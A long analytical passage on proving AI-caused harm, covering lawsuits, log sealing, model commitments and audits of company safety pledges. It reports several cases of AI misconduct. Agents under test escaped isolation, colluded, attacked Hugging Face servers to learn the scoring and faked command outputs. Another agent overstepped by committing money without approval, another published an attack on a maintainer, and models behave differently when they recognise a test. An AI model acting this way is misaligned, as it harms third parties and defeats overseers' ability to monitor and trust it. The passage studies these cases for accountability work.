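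Both counts could be right, since a chatbot may recommend a helpline in one reply and encourage despair in the next. Neither shows what Adam would have done without the chatbot. The transcript may include his own account of any treatment and of conversations with friends and family, but it leaves out whatever he didn't type and is not a full medical history.

An expert could replay the same conversation with a version of the model that has stronger safeguards and record how it replies. That might show that OpenAI could have built a safer product at the time, which would be important evidence of a design defect. But it can't show what the person would have done after a different reply. He might have talked to a parent, closed the app or opened another chatbot.

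Population statistics could help if they showed how much harmful replies raise the risk of suicide. Researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not receive such replies, which could be difficult because people in crisis may be more likely to raise the subject with a chatbot. If the replies raised the risk by half, one third of the suicides among people who received them would be excess deaths, so the replies would have contributed to many deaths without being the probable cause of any particular one.

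The companies can point out that American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though with exceptions. But in California, a defendant's conduct can be a legal cause of harm if it was a substantial factor, even if there were others. A family there could therefore win without proving that the chatbot was the only cause, or even the main one.

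OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the law on defective products doesn't apply. AI companies may argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech, or that they are protected by Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for other people's content. They also say it is hard to trace a particular reply to a design flaw, because it is hard to identify why a language model gave that reply. An expert can weaken this last argument by showing that the same conversation goes differently with one safeguard added, because the family then doesn't need to explain every step inside the model.

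In Florida, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 the judge allowed product liability claims about the design of the chatbot to proceed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's replies were protected speech. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

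### Recovered data from a Tesla crash

A jury decided a dispute over causation in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was looking for a phone he had dropped. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

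Tesla did not at first give the plaintiffs the car's full record of the crash. A forensic specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the Autopilot computer and found that the car had sent a file of video and sensor readings to Tesla's servers within minutes of the impact. Tesla then located its own copy. Its lawyers told the court that the company had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden it.

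The data let experts reconstruct what Autopilot had detected and what the driver was doing with the pedals. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road. It also argued that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

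Sensor data could not show whether the driver would have watched the road if he had trusted his car less, so the jury had to rely on other evidence, including his testimony that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

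The jury had already accepted that Tesla's conduct was a cause of the crash, and the 33% was its judgement of how much of the blame the company deserved, whereas the 17% excess share in the hospital example is an estimate of how likely it is that the software caused a given rejection.

### Dividing responsibility

Several parties can each be a but-for cause of the same harm. Suppose the vendor had advised the hospital to set its cut-off at 30, but the hospital chose 50. Ruth would have passed if the software had read her résumé correctly and given her 68. She would also have passed with her mistaken score of 31 if the hospital had taken the vendor's advice. A replay can establish both facts, but not how to divide the damages between the vendor and the hospital, which depends on what each had promised, what it knew and how careless it was.

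In Mobley's case, Lin distinguished between software that takes part in a decision and software that carries out an employer's own rule. If an employer uses a tool to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones, the tool is no different from a spreadsheet, and its developer would not be liable as the employer's agent. Workday now says that recruiters made all the disputed decisions, while the plaintiffs say its AI shaped them. To decide between these accounts, a court needs to know who set each criterion and how often employers followed the results.

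Some states limit companies' ability to avoid liability by blaming an AI system. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers have been unable to defend a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated hiring tool, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's civil rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing but doesn't have to. California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they are not liable because it acted autonomously. Defendants can still dispute that the system caused the harm.

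AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, make the division harder because the user may never see most of those steps. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Yao sorts interactions by who planned what and matches each type to rules that courts already apply to people.

| Type of interaction | Example | Closest existing rules |
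|---|---|---|
| The user controls every step | Editing text | Defective products and missing warnings |
| The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps | An agent arranges a speaking slot | Independent contractors, where courts ask who controlled the means |
| The AI advises and the user acts | A lawyer files a brief with cases supplied by a chatbot | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
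| The agent drifts away from the task | A companion chatbot starts to encourage self-harm | Employees who depart from their duties; strict product liability |

A case from March 2026 is an example of the second type. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

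Causation is fairly simple here, because Heyneman would presumably have refused if the agent had asked before committing the money. Responsibility is harder to assign, since a broad request to get someone into an event could be read as permission to pay for it. Yao addresses this by asking whether the user had ever accepted a large payment as part of the plan. The log can show that the agent never asked Heyneman to approve the payment, but it may not show whether he had been warned that the agent could spend money, which would matter to a claim against its developer.

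In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented, and defended them after others questioned whether they existed. The brief would not have contained the false citations without ChatGPT's output, but the lawyers had a professional duty to check them, and the court penalised the lawyers. A user without legal training or a duty to check citations might have a stronger claim against the developer if ChatGPT presented invented cases as real.

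One incident can also change type as it unfolds. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The operator had reportedly given the agent broad freedom to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write blog posts, though perhaps not to attack a named person, and did not review the post before it went online. A log of the agent's steps could show when it turned from fixing code to writing about the maintainer. A court would also need the agent's settings, defaults and accompanying instructions to decide whether the operator or the agent's developer should have required approval before publication.

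## Evidence that one side controls or can alter

A log can settle an argument about causation only if it is complete and nobody has changed it. The hospital and its vendor write the log that Ruth needs. If someone changed her score from 31 to 61 before handing over the log, her expert would conclude that a recruiter had turned her down. Ruth controls some evidence too, and could alter the time on her rejection email or make up the whole email. Either side could also mislead a court by showing only some of its genuine records.

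### What a company shows its auditor

A company that picks the data can make a gap disappear without editing any records. In the hospital's full records, 15% of applicants over 40 went forward (60 of 400), against 30% of younger ones. Suppose the company leaves out 200 of the rejected older applicants because their forms were "incomplete", but doesn't apply the same rule to younger ones. The older group's rate becomes 60 out of 200, also 30%. An auditor could catch this by comparing the number of files with an independent count, such as the number of confirmation emails the job site sent.

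The company may also choose which model the auditor tests, and may provide a newer version than the one that scored Ruth, or the same version with different instructions. It may also have produced most of the existing research, as the maker of TrueAllele had in *Pickett*.

A system can also behave better during a test than in ordinary use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. A screening vendor could recognise an auditor's account and send its CVs to a fairer model. An auditor who sees only the final answers may be unable to detect the switch. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, access to the model was decisive for spotting swapped answers. It helps if auditors submit test applications through the same public form as other applicants and compare the results with logs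 of real decisions.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test even if nobody at the company wants it to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models were shown 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

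The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record scored higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, so later models may do better still.

These figures measure whether models can recognise a test when asked directly. A model that can do this may never consider the question unprompted. Writing style also affected the scores. The identity of the model that had written a real-use record explained about 11% of the variation, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. But the paper also cites experiments in which changing the internal signals linked to test awareness changed how models behaved on safety tests, so awareness can affect the results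 of those tests.

Some models write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model did this so often that the results would have been unreliable. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it.

### Screenshots, missing prompts and invented chats

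Anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before taking a screenshot, and an image generator can produce a convincing picture of a chat that never happened. A genuine screenshot can also mislead. If a user tells a chatbot to play a cruel character and captures only the reply, the cruelty looks unprovoked. The user may also have regenerated the answer many times and shown only the worst one, which makes a rare reply look typical. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply 2% of the time, a user who generates 50 replies has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting at least one harmful one.

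In American federal courts, a party who offers a chat as evidence must produce enough support for a jury to find it genuine, which is a low standard. The other side can still dispute the chat at trial, and can also insist that the court consider any missing part that fairness requires.

People who want to use a conversation as evidence should export all of it, with timestamps, and keep the device and account intact. The most useful check is usually to compare the export with the company's own log. The two sides have opposite interests, so if the records match, both are probably genuine. If they differ, someone has to work out which one is wrong.

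Chat transcripts can be hard to authenticate. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, point out that a user can edit exported text without leaving a trace, and that a sharing link shows whatever the company's server currently holds. They cite the lawsuits by Adam Raine's parents and Megan Garcia as cases where authenticating the chats depends on ordinary legal methods, such as seizing devices or assuming that nobody tampered with the platform's logs.

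### Sealing a log with hashes

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash under the standard functions.

A hash chain uses this to protect a log. The computer joins each new entry to the previous entry's hash, and hashes the two together:

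hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Here are three entries from Ruth's log, with invented and shortened hashes.

| Log entry | Original hash | Hash if someone changes 31 to 61 |
|---|---|---|
| 23:52, application received | a41f | a41f |
| 23:53, score 31, cut-off 50, version 4.2 | 7c09 | d2e6 |
| 01:40, rejection email sent | e3b8 | 095a |

The change alters the hash of that entry and of every later one. The hospital could hide this by recalculating the rest of the chain, unless it had already given the latest hash to someone it doesn't control. If it sent the latest hash to a regulator every night, the regulator would learn nothing about the applicants but could later detect any change to entries logged before the hash was sent. The hospital could still alter an entry before sending that night's hash, or omit the entry altogether.

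Chats are harder to seal because users edit questions, regenerate answers and delete conversations. Xing and colleagues designed a system that records each question and answer, with the time and the model's settings, as one link in a chain. A regenerated answer starts a new branch and leaves the old one in place. The system combines the hashes at the ends of the branches into one hash for the conversation, then combines the conversation hashes into one for the account. The user and the company both sign the account hash, so neither can replace the history alone.

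This takes little time or storage. In a test account with 20 conversations and about 21 kilobytes of content per exchange, adding an exchange took about 9 milliseconds, and the security data took up 0.9% as much space as the chats. Xing and colleagues measured this on a local prototype, without network delays or many simultaneous users. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the parties may cheat. They aim to protect against users and companies that do, but they list as a limitation that the security analysis assumes both follow the protocol.

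A user can also choose which exchanges to share. The signatures would show that nobody had changed the selected ones, but an opponent would need the whole branch to see what came before them.

Hashes protect false entries as well as true ones. If the software recorded that Ruth had no payroll experience, when she had nineteen years of it, the chain would prove only that the software had recorded none. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes that AI agents attach to each claim a reference to its source (here, the résumé) and a hash of that source, so that an auditor can check one against the other. But Kadaboina acknowledges that the scheme doesn't prevent someone from inventing the source.

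### Proving which model gave the answer

An intact log may still record the wrong model. To guard against this, the vendor can publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its choice of model without revealing it. The vendor joins the model's weights file to a long random number, hashes them together and publishes the result. If a court orders the vendor to hand over the model that scored Ruth in April, her expert can hash the file and the random number again. A match proves that this is the model the vendor committed to.

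Committing to a model by hashing it takes little computing time. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a computer that hashes one gigabyte a second would finish in under two and a half minutes. The vendor should include the instructions and settings in the commitment, since they also affect the score. But the vendor could still commit to a fair model and use another one on real applicants.

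A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed model produced a particular score. The vendor rewrites the model's calculations as a series of equations and runs the model on Ruth's application. It then generates a proof that it knows a set of weights that matches the commitment and produces a score of 31 for this application. Ruth's expert can check the proof without seeing the weights. A vendor that had returned another applicant's score could not produce a valid proof.

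These proofs take a lot of computation for large models. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer methods are faster, and small scoring models need much less computation. The vendor also doesn't have to prove every decision. If it used the wrong model for 5% of applicants and an auditor demanded proofs for 50 randomly chosen decisions, the chance that the sample would include at least one decision made with the wrong model would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

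A valid proof doesn't show that the score was fair or that the input was true. If the vendor gave the model text that left out Ruth's experience, the proof would still be valid. A proof also can't expose a model that detects tests and behaves differently during them, because the same weights produce its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

Trusted hardware is faster but requires more trust. The chip has a protected area and a secret key from its manufacturer. When the vendor loads its program and model, the chip hashes them and signs a statement, called an attestation, of what it is running. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the vendor's commitment. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that the protected mode slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%.

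But the company under investigation often has the server in its own building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with those keys can forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, so attestations protect better against a remote hacker than against the server's owner.

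### Assigning blame from a sealed record

Harm can also result from the combined actions of AI agents from different companies, and each company has a reason to blame the others. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) aim to assign blame through a calculation that a hostile party can check. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system seals every message with hashes and ignores any that fail verification.

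Audita first removes commands whose effects never reached the accident. It then looks for the smallest set of remaining actions whose change would have prevented the harm, and grades each by

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| is the number of actions in that set and |W| is the number of others that the test must hold fixed. An action that was decisive on its own gets 1. If either of two commands would have been enough to cause the accident, the test must remove both, so each gets ½. The but-for test would clear both, as with Ruth's low score and her licence answer. Audita replays the event to confirm each cause, and finds an agent culpable only if the agent also broke a rule that applied to it.

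An agent can follow every rule and still injure someone through an honest mistake. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the agents' recorded conduct can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm. To do both, an auditor, whether a person or a program, would also have to know the right answer to the agent's task. Audita also depends on being able to rerun the system exactly, on agents influencing each other only through recorded messages, and on nobody stealing a signing key.

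In the tests, forged entries framed an innocent agent in all 450 trials with unsigned records but had no effect on signed ones. Insiders with valid keys could still arrange events so that an innocent agent really was a cause of the harm. They did so in all 600 trials, though Audita never found that agent culpable.

Du and Chen acknowledge that their "quantitative evidence is simulated". Their experiments used language models solving school maths problems, and robot accidents simulated from 42 public accident reports, but no physical robots or commercial systems. Audita scored perfectly on the simulated accidents, but the benchmark's correct answers rest on the same theory of responsibility as Audita does, which weakens the result as evidence. Changing only the rules that agents had to follow reversed the finding of culpability in about 70% of cases. On ordinary logs that nobody could rerun,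 a stripped-down version of Audita named the right agent 41% of the time, no better than a language model asked only to read the log.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done, on terms that show how much a company can control even when it cooperates.

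METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the outsiders' account. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which some tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. They looked for ways to cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the test was scored.

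OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, covers a longer period and gives more detail about the break-in. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

The company also describes earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the software store since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI blocked that route and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signals as warnings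 that the company missed and failed to act on.

The outside researchers could not test most of this account. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, their main actions, their reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the test. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, the events in May and the later compromise of its systems. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit didn't include confirming its claims. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers helped to validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired those advisers itself.

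The researchers also couldn't query the model responsible for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without it, nobody could replay the events with one condition changed, so the researchers had to rely on records of what had happened.

The researchers at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. OpenAI chose these with a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether this was enough, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. This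 is a good way to test a company's selection of data, though OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

The agents themselves had faked results in more than 7% of the transcripts, appearing to run one command while secretly running another. In one transcript, the command appears to print "REAL", but the output shown is "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found only obvious, small experiments, but they couldn't rule out more convincing fakes. A hash chain would not have exposed these fakes, because the entries were already false when they were logged.

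The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that the researchers noticed only later, and it tended to accept the agents' view of their own behaviour. METR warns that it might also have lied without the researchers noticing.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some figures as trade secrets. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. It also admits that some of its decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by a concern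 that companies might stop inviting outsiders.

The two reports broadly agree on the attack, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI used the outsiders' findings in its own report, and the outsiders used OpenAI's data and relied on published timelines for some technical details. Hugging Face had published a 23-page account in July, but OpenAI contributed to that too, according to Fortune (2026). The two reports also differ in small ways. METR describes an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. They may have counted different things, but a reader can't check without the transcripts.

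The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already called for AI companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. Evaluators embedded in a company would have more time than these three researchers had. But OpenAI gave the researchers access voluntarily. Goyal and colleagues note that California's reporting law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that the break-in did not trigger it.

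## Checking whether companies keep their ethical commitments

Where the law requires little, outsiders often have to rely on companies' ethical commitments, which are public promises about how an organisation will build, test or use AI. A broken promise can matter in court if it is part of a contract, as in the remaining claims against UnitedHealth. But most promises about AI aren't part of a contract, and outsiders can't easily tell whether companies have kept them.

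### From a promise to a score

Suppose the vendor of Ruth's screening software makes two promises on its website: "We test for unfair bias" and "We publish a Bias Test Report on each new version before any customer can use it". To check either promise, someone has to settle what the words mean, choose a criterion, decide what evidence would meet it, and give a score.

| Step | "We test for unfair bias" | "We publish a Bias Test Report on each new version before any customer can use it" |
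|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | Which versions, groups and measures? How large a gap is unfair? | What counts as a new version? |
| Criterion | Before release, the vendor compared selection rates by age, race and sex, and acted on any gap above 5 points | A public report with that title, covering that version, appeared before the first customer used it |
| Evidence | Dated test plans and results, and records of any changes | An archived copy of the report and the vendor's release notes |
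| Score | 1 if the records show every part, otherwise 0 | 1 if the report came first, otherwise 0 |

If the vendor tested version 4.2 for race and sex but not for age, it scores 0 on bias testing. The vendor could fairly object that it never promised to test for age, and a scorer who required only some kind of test would give it 1. The score therefore depends on how the scorer reads the promise as well as on what the vendor did.

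A promise to publish a report by the time a product is released leaves less to argue about. If customers got version 4.2 on 3 March and the report appeared on 20 March, the vendor broke its promise, regardless of how anyone defines fairness. But the vendor could have kept the promise by publishing a two-page report with no useful information.

Even a fairly exact commitment can leave room for dispute about whether a company kept it. In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models they released to the public. In March 2025, Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that summarises a model's tests and limits. It published one about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release "experimental", so whether it broke its promise depends on whether the promise covers experimental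 releases.

A check can establish that a policy exists, that staff followed it, or that it worked, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. The vendor's written policy on bias testing shows only that the policy exists. Dated test results for version 4.2 would show that staff ran the tests. To show that the policy worked, the vendor would need evidence that testing made its software fairer, such as selection rates before and after it fixed a problem the tests had found. If the policy covers only race and sex, the vendor could follow it fully and its software could still mark Ruth down for her age.

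A company may not know that it isn't following its own policy. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its technology. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, and then raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Before the disclosure, an outsider who checked whether Anthropic had a policy on such filters would have found one and given the company full marks.

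### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments cover safety testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI to address major social problems. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

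Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording, and wrote a criterion for each. For "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. They searched company documents by hand and with an AI search tool, and counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

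Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people who each said "yes" at random about half the time would agree on about half the scores, so 76% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

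The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell the models. None met the criterion for helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic met the criterion for sharing information with governments.

High scores need to be interpreted as carefully as low ones. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but half of them had no models that produced either and got full marks because they had nothing to label. The other half averaged 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step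 even when a company also did something that contradicted it, so Meta's point isn't evidence that children are safer.

The lowest average was for protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and none got all three points. The paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because the average would be only 21% even if the other five companies had each earned two points.

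The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The members may have kept more of their commitments, or they may have more staff to write about them. The commitments also fit some companies poorly, since a business that mostly uses other developers' models has few model weights of its own to protect. The study can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior, because it did not measure what they were doing before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment and what they would have done anyway.

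### Two indexes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their general-purpose models, including the training data, computing power, risks and effects on society. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

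The scores behind the 18-point fall aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. If ten companies average 58 and their scores don't change, adding three newcomers that average 20 lowers the overall average to 49, even though no company has disclosed less. An analyst would compare the same companies on the same indicators to measure a real decline.

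Companies often published safety test results with little third-party involvement and too little detail about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. An outsider could therefore confirm that a company had reported a result, but not that the result was correct. The index also measures openness rather than good conduct, so a company that fully disclosed how little it had tested for bias could score better than one that tested carefully and published nothing.

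The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relies more on judgement. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators. The institute collected public documents and the companies' survey answers until 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Worst grade |
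|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | F |
| Existential safety (preventing catastrophe from very capable AI) | 4 | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | D- |

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the index with a C+ (2.66), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The article cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

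Small differences in these grades mean little. A B- starts at 2.7 on the Future of Life Institute's scale. If one of the seven experts had graded Anthropic a third of a letter higher in every area, its average would have risen by about 0.04, roughly enough for a B-. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed. It also organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, so it isn't a neutral observer. The gap between a C+ and an F is much too large for one expert's opinion to explain, but it could reflect assumptions that most of the panel shared.

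Both indexes score companies at one moment, so they can miss changes to a company's promises. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says this eroded the voluntary system before governments had replaced it with anything durable. A scorer who read only the new wording might conclude that a company was keeping all its promises, so scorers need a dated copy of the old wording to show what the company gave up.

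### What a low score proves

Under Wang and colleagues' method, a score of zero means the researchers did not find enough published evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or it may have kept it and published nothing. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof.

A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise when companies that keep the promise usually publish evidence of it. Suppose 60 out of 100 companies protect their model weights properly, and 30 of those describe how. Of the 40 that don't protect them, four publish something convincing enough to pass. The other 66 companies score zero, and 30 of them, or 45%, have kept their promise. A zero therefore lowers an outsider's estimate of the chance that a company kept its promise from 60% to 45%, which makes it only weak evidence of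 a breach.

Now suppose the promise concerns something companies like to advertise, and 57 of the 60 that keep it publish evidence. Only 39 companies score zero, and three of them, or 8%, have kept their promise. Silence is much stronger evidence of a broken promise here. If the promise was to publish a report, the absence of a report is itself the breach.

Companies have reasons to keep some information private. Details of how they protect model weights could help someone steal them, and companies may not be free to reveal what they have told a government or another company. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

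Some companies have responded to their critics, but seldom in a form that anyone could check against a score. When Reuters asked about the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced. xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply: "Legacy media lies." *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time for that edition. Survey answers fill gaps in the public record, but they still depend on companies reporting accurately about themselves.

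*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a longer reply that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in October 2026 to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation. Among other things, Calvin had criticised the company for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, conceded that the company had made some mistakes, and listed costly things it had done for safety, such as supporting California's SB 53 and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. His list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety. It doesn't show that the company kept the commitment Calvin asked about, and Amodei didn't say that it had.

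### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

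The auditor compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age, so an audit would not have helped Ruth much. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a terrible result and still comply, although this would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job applicant might. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

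Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the researchers could not tell how many had broken the law. Some employers may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow reading, the tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override conclusions based on other factors. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it is exempt without having to tell anyone.

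The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool covered by the law, which nobody outside the companies knows. If all of them did, about 5% complied. If only 20 did, 90% complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit doesn't show whether an employer obeyed or broke the law.

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a worse result could also have stopped using its tool or decided that the law didn't apply, and then published nothing.

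Unlike students, a regulator can ask employers what they use. But *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was enforcing the law poorly. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They could not confirm these, for the same reason that Wright and colleagues could not call a missing audit a violation, but the findings gave the department a list of employers to question.

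The department had relied mainly on complaints, and received only two in the law's first two years. Most applicants can't tell whether software scored them, so the low number doesn't show that employers were complying. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, operators misdirected about three quarters of the calls.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

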